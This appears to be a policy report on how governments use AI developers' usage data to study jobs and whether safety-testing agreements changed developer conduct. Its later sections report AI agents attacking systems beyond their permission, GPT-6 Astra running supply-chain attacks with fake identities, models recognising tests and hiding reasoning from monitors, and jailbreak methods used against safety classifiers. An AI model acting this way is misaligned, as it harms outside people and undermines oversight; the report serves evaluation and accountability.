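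The data also doesn't measure outcomes. Claude can judge from a transcript whether it seems to have completed a task, but not whether the user sent the email, whether the report was good, or whether the company hired one fewer analyst.

Anthropic launched a survey in April 2026 to try to fill some of these gaps. It linked about 9,700 people's answers to their use of Claude, looking at up to 20 sessions each. The survey includes information that transcripts don't, such as a person's actual occupation and experience. But the respondents are not much like the general workforce. About 30% work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% are women. The survey also leaves out people who rarely use Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that the sample is unrepresentative, and that people's own reports can't rule out that they are losing skills.

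### Errors in sorting

Anthropic describes accurate classification as "a moving target", partly because AI systems may increasingly interact with each other in ways that simple classifiers can't capture. Even a good classifier can be badly wrong about rare activities. For example, if 500 of 100,000 conversations are about farming, a classifier might label all 500 correctly but also mislabel 0.5% of the others as farming. That adds almost 500 false matches, so about half of the conversations labeled as farming are about something else, even though the classifier is right 99.5% of the time.

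This is a problem for Australia because the MoU singles out agriculture and natural resources, along with healthcare and financial services. In Coverdale's British results, farming, fishing and forestry ranked fourth of the 15 groups for use of Claude relative to jobs, but he thinks this is most likely noise from a tiny sample. Conversations in the Australian data matched only 171 distinct tasks, compared with 3,258 worldwide.

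A more basic mismatch is that the MoU names industries, while the Index sorts by occupation. So an accountant at a mining company counts under finance, and a programmer at a hospital counts under computing. Officials who want to know how AI is changing mining would need data on who employs the users, which the Index doesn't have.

### Control over the method

Anthropic decides which conversations to sample, what to ask about them, what counts as automation and when to publish. The Index has no fixed timetable, and in mid-November 2026 Anthropic's public dashboard was still dated 26 June. A government that wanted to follow a sudden change in the labour market could not count on new data that month or that quarter.

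Anthropic also has an interest in the results, because it benefits if people think Claude helps workers rather than replaces them. In its briefing for the Australian media, it highlighted the finding that 54.5% of use is augmentation. But there is no sign that it has hidden less favorable findings, and it did publish the 77% automation figure for business use.

Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic releases the data under an open licence, and Coverdale did his analysis without asking the company for anything. He could not check the sorting, because the classification system is proprietary and the conversations are private. A mistake in the sorting would affect everyone who uses the data.

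In 2026 Anthropic piloted a more open arrangement in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude use, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the results independently. Anthropic acknowledged in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that AI labs' published analyses often answer the labs' own questions rather than those of outside researchers. The pilot addresses that problem, but Anthropic still controls who can ask the questions.

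### Studies by other developers

OpenAI and Microsoft have published similar studies. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort more than a million conversations from consumer accounts, and found that by mid-2025 about 73% of messages were unrelated to work. In Anthropic's Australian sample, personal use and coursework together made up 54%. The two figures cover different countries and dates, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the two companies' customers use AI quite differently. OpenAI's study left out business accounts, so it too has a gap in its coverage of employers.

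*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of 200,000 Bing Copilot conversations, also used O*NET. It dealt better with one weakness of the Index by classifying each conversation twice, by what the user wanted to achieve and by what the AI did. If someone asks how to print a document, the user wants to operate office equipment, while the AI is teaching someone to use it. The two classifications can have opposite implications for jobs, because the AI is helping the office worker but doing the trainer's work.

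Google is harder to compare, because its DeepMind MoU with Britain doesn't name a dataset on how people use its Gemini models.

A government can't add these studies together to get a national total, because they cover different periods and kinds of account and sort conversations into different categories. To fix this, the companies would have to agree on common definitions and report totals as well as percentages, which none of the published MoUs calls for.

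### Do governments get anything extra?

Anthropic's promise to share Index data with Australia may cover only its public releases. The company published its brief on Australia the day it announced the MoU. The brief covers states, tasks and occupations, but not the four industries that the MoU names.

There is a slightly stronger hint in Britain that officials may receive private data. When Anthropic extended its Economic Futures Programme to the UK and Europe, it promised "additional, more granular data" on how people there use AI. But the programme is for researchers and practitioners as well as policymakers, so this could mean better public data instead.

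On the public evidence, the clauses on economic data give governments little that they couldn't already download, though officials may receive unpublished tables or briefings that neither side has mentioned. One benefit of using public data is that academics and unions can check the same figures that ministers use. But Australia could reasonably ask for more. Anthropic has already run studies that outsiders designed, and it could do the same for a government that wanted to know about its farms, mines, hospitals and banks.

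## What have governments learned about jobs from this data?

Governments have learned something from usage data about the tasks people use AI for, but very little about what happens to jobs. To find out who loses work or pay, they need payroll or tax records, which AI companies don't have. Stanford economists produced the most useful study so far by combining the Anthropic Economic Index with American payroll records. Official use of developers' data is best documented in Britain, but no known policy decision there is clearly based on it.

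### What a labour ministry needs to know

In June 2026 the British government founded the AI Economics Institute, a research body that the Treasury and DSIT run together. Its prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), lists the questions it wants to answer. They include how firms and regions adopt AI, how the mix of tasks in a job changes, and what happens to employment and wages in different occupations and income groups. The Index can help with only some of this:

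| Question | What the Index offers | Where a better answer could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Which employers use AI? | Little, because it doesn't identify them | Surveys of firms |
| Which tasks do people use AI for? | Detailed answers about Claude users | The same data from several developers |
| Who loses work, or never gets hired? | Nothing direct | Payroll and tax records |
| Whose pay changes? | Nothing direct | Payroll and tax records |
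| Did AI cause the change? | Nothing by itself | Records that link AI use to employment |

### How many firms and workers use AI?

The US Census Bureau runs a nationally representative survey every two weeks that asks firms about their AI use. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use at the end of June was in line with those plans.

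The longer trend is harder to interpret because the bureau changed its question in November 2025, from whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". A bakery that used AI only to write job adverts might have answered no before the change and yes after it, so some of the growth across that date may come from the new wording.

The answer also depends on whether one counts firms or people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but that the share was 32% when weighted by employment. This means that the average firm using AI was

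(0.32 ÷ 0.18) ÷ (0.68 ÷ 0.82) ≈ 2.1

times as large as the average firm that wasn't. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used it. But many adopters used it narrowly: *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that 57% of them had it in three or fewer business functions.

Workers report more AI use than their employers do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure with a survey of individuals, about 41% of whom used generative AI for work in November 2025. Firms that report using AI employ only 32% of workers. Even if all of those workers used it, about nine percentage points would be unaccounted for, presumably including people who use AI at work without their employer counting it. This estimate is rough because the two surveys cover different populations.

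Usage data has the advantage of including workers' conversations with Claude whether or not their employers know about them. But a ministry still couldn't tell from the Index which industries have a lot of hidden use.

### The gap among young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on jobs, using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. It matched job titles to occupations, then sorted the occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to AI, based on ratings from an earlier study that used OpenAI's GPT-4 model.

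Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. It grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure compares the two changes:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. It arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than because they dismissed more of them. Older workers had no comparable gap, and the change has so far affected employment more than basic pay.

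Payroll records show that hiring fell but not how people in those jobs were using AI. The economists therefore used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate occupations in which Claude users mostly automate tasks from those in which they mostly work through tasks with Claude. The declines were concentrated in the automating occupations. In the others, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This is probably the most important finding about jobs that has drawn on developers' data. The Index is public, so the economists needed no agreement with Anthropic to use it.

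The result depends on one company's customers, so a few accountants who use Claude could determine whether accountancy counts as an automating occupation. The main results use the March 2025 edition of the Index, which covered only consumer use. In an appendix, the economists repeated the analysis with three later editions that include business use through the API.

### Did AI cause the gap?

The Stanford economists call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations existed before ChatGPT. National surveys also show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the update, adds that the estimates become more sensitive to the choice of method once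 they allow for overall changes in each firm's hiring.

Interest rates are the main rival explanation. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) cites researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, who point out that rates began to rise in early 2022 and hit industries such as finance and information, which are also among the most exposed to AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that studies in the US and UK have found weaker hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs beginning in 2022. That is a little early for AI to be the whole explanation, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year.

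But higher interest rates don't easily explain why the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, or why it is concentrated among young workers in occupations where people use Claude for automation. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### How the measures can disagree

ADP's records show a 19% gap among young workers, but total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed group of occupations gained about 4%. Employment of all workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, and much of the gap therefore reflects a shift in young people's jobs from exposed occupations to others.

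Such a shift can easily leave graduate unemployment figures unchanged. A computing graduate who takes a warehouse job counts as employed, and one who goes back to university and stops looking for work isn't counted as unemployed, though both may have lost the career they trained for.

The British assessment describes a 2025 Danish study in which adopting AI had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours, even among heavy daily users. AI agents were much less capable then, and Danish employers may hire differently from American ones. The study is still a good reason not to assume that the American payroll gap will appear in every country.

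The official figures can be unreliable too. *AI is boosting UK productivity, but it's coming at a cost* (Sharma) describes research by economists at the London School of Economics on the period from late 2024 to early 2026. British tax records suggest that the number of people in work fell by 133,000, while the official statistics show a rise of 377,000. A gap of half a million workers could easily hide an effect of AI, and better data from AI companies would be of limited use to governments without reliable employment figures. *Is AI observable in the UK productivity statistics?* (Aubrey, 2026) found a similar problem with productivity, which has grown much faster since 2019 when measured using tax records rather than the labour force survey.

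### What officials have done with the data

The British assessment, published in January 2026, cites Anthropic's usage research in one of its 21 footnotes, to support the claim that people are more likely to automate work, rather than get help with it, when they use AI agents than when they use chatbots. That research was about software development, so the government was generalizing from programmers. It relied on the IMF, the OECD, official surveys and academic studies for its main findings on jobs.

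In the assessment, the UK government also wrote that employment of young workers in highly exposed occupations "fell by 13%", citing the first version of the Stanford study. But 13% was the decline relative to less exposed workers. Almost a year later, employment of the highly exposed young workers had still fallen by only about 11%.

The AI Economics Institute should eventually have more information to work with. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) includes a joint statement with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies commit to close collaboration, including sharing insights about AI use in Britain, partly by building on what they already publish. Like the MoUs, the statement doesn't list datasets or set a timetable for delivering them, but the government promised a working group with the four companies by the end of June.

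In a separate pledge, the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), 37 employers, including HSBC, BT and Rolls-Royce, commit to sharing aggregated data on how they adopt AI. They "remain in control of what they choose to provide", so a company that has stopped hiring graduates because of AI can leave that out unless the law requires it to be reported. Several signatories, such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Salesforce, also sell AI products. Most signatories are large, and in official British figures 36% of large firms use AI, compared with 14% of the smallest.

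Simon Johnson, the Nobel prize-winning economist who chairs the Institute, has said that AI companies have not turned down any request for data, according to *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records*, a page on the news aggregator HeadTopics. This suggests that Britain may already receive more data than the public can download. But it is unclear what the Institute has asked for, and the companies may not have had a difficult request yet.

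The Institute doesn't set policy, so its effect on decisions will be indirect. In October 2026 the minister John Healey announced more than £600 million ahead of the Budget and promised that AI would not "leave workers behind" (Koopman, 2026, *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package*). Usage data could inform this sort of decision, but the Institute was less than five months old and had had little time to collect and analyse data. When Rachel Reeves made the economic case for AI as chancellor that June, she cited the OECD (Reeves, *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*).

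Britain's MoU with Anthropic has had a more visible effect on employment services. The GOV.UK assistant that grew out of it will help people look for work and get careers advice, according to Quinn in *UK Gov Turns to Claude for Careers Advice*. But the assistant uses Claude itself and requires no economic data.

Australia plans to use the Index to study how AI may affect employment, according to *Australia, Anthropic sign AI safety & research deal* (Tarre, 2026). It is unclear whether the Index has influenced an Australian decision. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's note on AI adoption uses three public surveys, which cover firms, their senior leaders and individuals.

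### Useful detail from an interested party

Anthropic presents the Index as an alternative to surveys and forecasts because it records what people do with Claude. This is a good argument for using it to study tasks. A survey can ask managers whether their company uses AI, but few could say how often their staff use it to check a contract or to write one from scratch.

The argument from speed is weaker. The Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks and the Stanford economists plan to update their main results every month, while Anthropic publishes the Index irregularly. Britain has more to gain from faster data, since its January 2026 assessment had to use adoption figures from the previous July.

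Relying on one vendor also gives that vendor influence over the debate, even if it is honest. Anthropic's definition of automation now affects which occupations economists think AI is replacing. A narrower definition that excluded feedback loops, which Anthropic counts as automation, could move some occupations from one side of the Stanford comparison to the other.

Officials and economists have discussed new taxes as part of the AI Economics Institute's work, according to Okaz's *هل تدفع الروبوتات الضرائب؟*, which relays a Daily Telegraph report. The options include taxes on owning or running AI systems, in case AI reduces the income tax that workers pay. The talks are at an early stage and the government has decided nothing. The companies that might pay such a tax also supply the usage data, so the government would need some way to check their figures.

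### What would make the data more useful

Data from several developers would reduce the dependence on Anthropic, but adding up their users would count people who use more than one service multiple times. Suppose that 30% of workers use Claude and 50% use ChatGPT. The share who use at least one of them could be anywhere from 50%, if everyone who uses Claude also uses ChatGPT, to 80%, if nobody uses both. To find the actual share, the government would need to match users across companies or survey people about every service they use.

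A statistics office could write the common definitions that the developers lack. Even the word "augmentation" is ambiguous. The Stanford economists replaced it with "complementary usage" because growth economists already use "labour-augmenting" for technology that multiplies the amount of effective labour. If every developer used the same terms, outsiders could check new results quickly. Coverdale has already published software that repeats his British analysis on each new edition of the Index.

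The most valuable improvement would be to link AI use to tax records, which is Johnson's aim for the Institute. AI companies know which businesses buy their products and how much they use them. The tax authority, HMRC, knows whom those businesses employ and what they pay. Researchers could match the two sets of records inside a secure facility, remove the names, and compare firms before and after they adopted AI:

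estimated effect = change at firms that adopted AI − change at similar firms that didn't

If the number of junior staff fell by 8% at the adopters and by 2% at the others, the estimate would be a fall of six percentage points.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't might not show how AI affects jobs. Fast-growing companies may be more likely to buy AI, which would make AI look good for employment. Firms may also stop hiring because they expect to use AI, before they have bought any. And if adopters take customers from firms that don't use AI, jobs disappear at those firms, which makes the comparison misleading. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention problems of this kind with such studies.

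Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researchers decide who gets to use AI. The AI Security Institute has piloted a study in which a representative sample of British workers carried out tasks based on the O*NET catalogue under controlled conditions. Such a study needs no data from a developer. It can show whether AI makes people better at a task, but not whether an employer would respond by hiring fewer people.

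The Tony Blair Institute has urged Britain's statistics office to add commercial data to its core economic statistics faster, and argued that the AI Economics Institute will need robust data to be effective. Enterprise accounts would be the natural place to start, because a business is much easier to match to tax records than an individual with a personal account, and HeadTopics reports that the AI companies' published figures generally leave enterprise accounts out. So far the British government has committed only to "explore" what tax data researchers could use.

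## Have the agreements changed what developers do?

Government testing has led OpenAI and Anthropic to fix faults in their safeguards, and Anthropic to redesign one safeguard. Most of what outsiders know about these fixes comes from the companies themselves. There is much less evidence that testing affects releases. Apart from models that the US government restricted by order or request, there seems to be no public case of a developer delaying, narrowing or cancelling a release because of a test under one of these agreements.

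### From thanks to a delayed release

The more a developer gives up to act on test results, the stronger the evidence that it takes them seriously. Praise for the testers is weak evidence, because a company can offer it whether or not it learned anything. Fixing a fault is stronger evidence, because it takes some engineering time. Delaying a release would be the strongest, because the company would lose revenue and perhaps a lead over rivals.

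| Evidence, from weak to strong | Cost to the developer | Documented cases |
|---|---|---|
| The developer or the government praises the testing | None | Google DeepMind, on tests since 2023; CAISI, on "voluntary product improvements" |
| Testers report a problem, with no known fix | None | UK AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
| The developer fixes a fault | Hours to weeks of work | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 |
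| The developer redesigns a safeguard | Probably much more work | Anthropic, 2025 |
| The developer delays, narrows or cancels a release | Revenue, and time in which rivals can catch up | None clearly due to a test under an agreement |

Several official claims are weak evidence that the agreements changed what developers do. When CAISI announced its new agreements in May 2026, NIST gave no example of a product improvement from the more than 40 evaluations completed by then. Isaac and Larter wrote that UK AISI has tested Google DeepMind's most capable models since November 2023, but they named no fault that the company fixed as a result. Testing may well have led to fixes that were not mentioned. Companies have a reason not to disclose even repaired weaknesses, because a description could help attackers look for similar ones.

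### Faults that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed

The best evidence of change dates from 12 September 2025, when both companies published accounts of their work with CAISI and UK AISI.

CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that a skilled attacker could have used to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI wrote that it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

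That is a fast repair of a serious problem, and good evidence that government testers can make a product safer. However, CAISI used its early access mainly to learn how the system worked and attacked the product itself after release, so the flaws were apparently in the public version until CAISI found them.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Some led OpenAI to change the product, correct how it enforced its policies, or further train its classifiers, which are filter models that screen for dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI also corrected configuration errors that let harmful material pass without triggering any filter. It did not say how long these repairs took or whether every report led to a fix.

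OpenAI says UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Getting past all the layers at once now took sophisticated techniques, and the testers set off many warnings while working them out. OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker during those failed attempts and banned the account.

Government testers attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that protect Claude against jailbreaks, both before and after release. They got past early versions with misleading statements, disguised wording and requests broken into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the weakness to misleading statements and improved its detection of disguised requests. The testers also built software that refines attacks automatically, and Anthropic was still using one of the resulting jailbreaks to improve its defences when it published its account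 of the testing. Anthropic did not say how many weaknesses the testers found or how long the repairs took.

Neither institute has published its own list of these fixes. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) mentions "concrete security improvements" and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The AI Security Institute did the same. The institutes presumably would have objected if the posts were false, so the fixes are very likely real. But an institute that wants to keep its access has little reason to add that a company was slow or ignored some of the reports.

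### A redesigned safeguard

The most substantial change in these accounts came after government testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request. The jailbreak hid harmful exchanges from Anthropic's filters. Anthropic wrote that the discovery led it to "fundamentally restructure" the safeguard to deal with the underlying class of weakness, which goes further than blocking that one method.

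A redesign is better evidence of influence than a patch because it takes more work and can stop attacks nobody has tried yet. But Anthropic did not describe the old or new design, or say how long the change took or how well the new version held up when the same testers attacked it.

Anthropic also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, to build a classifier that detects attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. Anthropic used the classifier on real Claude conversations and planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A company would find it hard to build this alone, since much of the relevant knowledge is classified. But the NNSA is not a safety institute and this partnership was separate from the testing agreements, so the classifier is evidence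 for the value of government expertise in general more than for the value of those agreements.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra

The 2025 accounts describe faults that the companies were willing to publicize after fixing them. UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra is a harder case, because the institute found a problem with the model's behaviour that has no quick fix. It tested Astra before OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, and published a report on 28 September.

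The institute tested whether Astra would attack systems it had no permission to access. It based the test on real incidents in which AI models had attacked open-source projects. The institute gave Astra a very difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the responses to Astra's actions, so it couldn't harm a real system.

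In some runs, Astra left the exercise and carried out a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the real target depends on. It created fake identities, made harmless contributions to a project to build trust, and then submitted malicious code. It also used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one.

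OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, gives a different figure, with Astra attacking in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. The two figures probably come from different sets of runs or different ways of counting, so they should not be compared directly. When UK AISI made it more explicit that the internet was off limits, the rate in the card fell to 2 of 500 runs (0.4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 1.4%). Clearer instructions therefore prevented most but not all of the attacks, and many customers will not think to write such instructions.

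According to the card, Astra asked for permission first in 81% of cases. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. In 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was automated.

The main doubt about these results is whether Astra behaved this way because it knew the environment was fake. It often considered that possibility and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nobody could be hurt, the test would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. A model that makes this mistake could do real damage, so the finding is weaker but still relevant.

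### Did the result change the launch?

Judging by the public evidence, the agreements have probably not changed much about what developers do. The card's section on the test describes no change that OpenAI made in response. Its change log lists six updates between 9 and 29 September, and none of them mentions UK AISI.

OpenAI launched Astra with a new system that monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation if it detects a serious problem. UK AISI thinks this kind of protection may be needed. But OpenAI wrote that its internal use of Astra had shaped these safeguards, and that it had based the monitoring on a system it already ran for its own staff. UK AISI also acknowledged that OpenAI's standard safeguards, some of which were off during the test, are designed to block this sort of attack. OpenAI may have looked at the result and reasonably concluded that its existing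 plans covered it.

The test was still valuable because its result was the opposite of what OpenAI found in its own tests. In one, OpenAI planted a tempting but forbidden shortcut in the software around a hacking exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. In another, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. OpenAI concluded from these and other tests that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol.

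Both sets of results can be right, because the tests gave Astra different opportunities to misbehave. Training may have taught it not to use a planted shortcut without teaching it not to attack systems on the wider internet. OpenAI warned that its shortcut test provides limited evidence about other tasks. But the card's section on UK AISI's attack test gives no figures for Sol, the model Astra replaced. A customer who read that section on launch day would have learned that Astra sometimes attacked outside software, but not that UK AISI found it did so more than four times as often as Sol.

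UK AISI also examined how easily people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning, and the results were worrying:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem, in human working time, that the model solves half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Samples in which the model followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning | 48% | 93% |

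A monitor has less to read when a model can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning, and a model that can control the form of its reasoning might be able to hide something in it. UK AISI did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors, and it thought the maths result might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems during training.

It also reported a fault in OpenAI's service, which gives testers and customers summaries of the model's reasoning. In long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing, so anyone relying on them to supervise the model would have had little to read. This fault looks much easier to fix than a tendency to attack outsiders, but the card's section on these tests does not mention a fix.

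### Releases on the developers' own timetable

The government institutes did not get enough time to finish testing Astra, which suggests that their tests could not hold up its release. UK AISI could not complete its tests of how easily Astra could be monitored while working as an agent, and it warned that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Apollo Research, a private organization that looks for deception in AI models, had three days. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was so short and the model so often recognized tests. OpenAI published these warnings in the card and released the model.

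The public usually sees a government's findings after the model is already on sale. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives the release date of o1, and the AI Security Institute dates its reports on its website:

| Model | Released | Findings published | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 |
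| GPT-6 Astra, on supply-chain attacks | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, on a hardened network | 3 September 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 89 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, on a hardened network | Mid-November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | About 14 |

Because of these gaps, a company rarely has to defend a release against a full government report before deciding whether to go ahead. The gaps don't prove that developers ignored the results, since testers can give private feedback earlier, and the Astra card included a summary of the findings on supply-chain attacks.

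The tests published in December produced a serious finding but had no visible effect on a launch. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

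The network was easier to attack than it sounds, because no security staff were watching, one important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. Even so, the models came up with new techniques and built their own tools, which no model had done on the institute's earlier practice networks.

OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before these findings appeared. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's response that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the model went on sale with tighter safeguards against risky hacking requests. Testers had used a version with reduced safeguards, and the public version would have had stronger ones whatever they found, so the tighter safeguards do not show that testing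 changed the release.

The clearest response came from the British government, whose National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reconsider their defences and to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Testing can be worth paying for because it leads to such advice, even if the developer changes nothing.

### Releases without disclosed government testing

The public sometimes can't tell whether a government tested a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report alongside it. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. One of those commitments was to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

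The dispute was largely about disclosure. UK AISI could have tested the model thoroughly, and the public would not have known from what Google published at launch. Isaac and Larter later said that the institute has tested the company's most capable models since 2023, but this doesn't settle the question because they didn't specify which models it received before release and which after.

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 is a clearer case, since the company reportedly declined to give UK AISI the model beforehand. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Whatever its reasons, Anthropic evidently did not treat testing by the institute as a condition for release.

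### What made developers stop

Developers held back some of their work in 2026, but mainly because of their own findings or because something had gone wrong. OpenAI's own staff made the most important finding about Astra. They asked the model to attack a widely used browser, and after 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, which it then took another 12 hours to adapt to the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

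OpenAI concluded from its investigation that Astra had reached "Critical", the level in its safety rules for models that could attack well-defended systems without human help. The rules then required OpenAI to add safeguards, and at first it gave only a limited set of organizations access to the model's more advanced hacking abilities. This restriction belongs at the strong end of the scale, but OpenAI imposed it under its own rules.

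OpenAI had already tightened its rules for training and testing after an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke out of one of its internal hacking tests and into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. It tightened the rules again once it realized Astra might be Critical, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them.

One government test did contribute to a pause, but because of what happened during the test rather than its results. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was running hacking exercises with live internet access when agents began acting against real people and organizations. It found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one long series of connected actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source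 project, but a human rejected it.

The institute was partly responsible. It had switched off the models' hacking safeguards and, as OpenAI pointed out, had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that both security controls and the model's behaviour had failed. It paused some outside hacking evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring, as part of a wider review that also covered incidents in its own testing.

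Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulated test, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5 (eWeek). It warned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. The British incident may have contributed to the drop, but this is unproven, because Anthropic had found similar failures itself and was still reviewing the institute's records when it published the figures.

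### What would have happened anyway?

Even a documented fix doesn't show how much difference the agreements made, because the developer might have found the same fault without them. Both companies already used other outside testers. Anthropic lists METR, a research organization, alongside the two government institutes. For Astra, OpenAI used Apollo Research, the security companies Irregular and Gray Swan, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

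Some of this private testing is extensive. Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, and Sol solved 34. SecureBio tested a version of Astra with reduced safeguards, so governments are no longer the only outsiders with access to such versions.

Government testing does add expertise and new findings. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined conventional hacking with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and few teams are expert in both. UK AISI's supply-chain test found a problem, contrary to OpenAI's own results. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while the same model broke into UK AISI's hardened network, although the targets were too different for a strict comparison.

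The companies could make the added value much easier to measure by publishing how many faults more than one team found. Suppose that UK AISI found 12 faults in a model and private testers found 20, and that 8 faults were on both lists. Then 4 of the institute's 12 were new, and those 4 are its real contribution. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faults there are in total:

estimated total = (faults found by the first team × faults found by the second) ÷ faults found by both

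In this example, the estimated total is 12 × 20 ÷ 8 = 30 faults. The two teams together found 24, so about 6 would remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. But both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate would still be more informative than saying that the collaboration was valuable.

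It is also hard to tell whether the agreements led to the testing. UK AISI was already working on OpenAI's biological safeguards when the company signed its MoU with the British government, so the MoU can't have caused that work, though it may have helped to keep it going. The evidence for the American agreements is stronger, because both companies signed them before the work they described in 2025.

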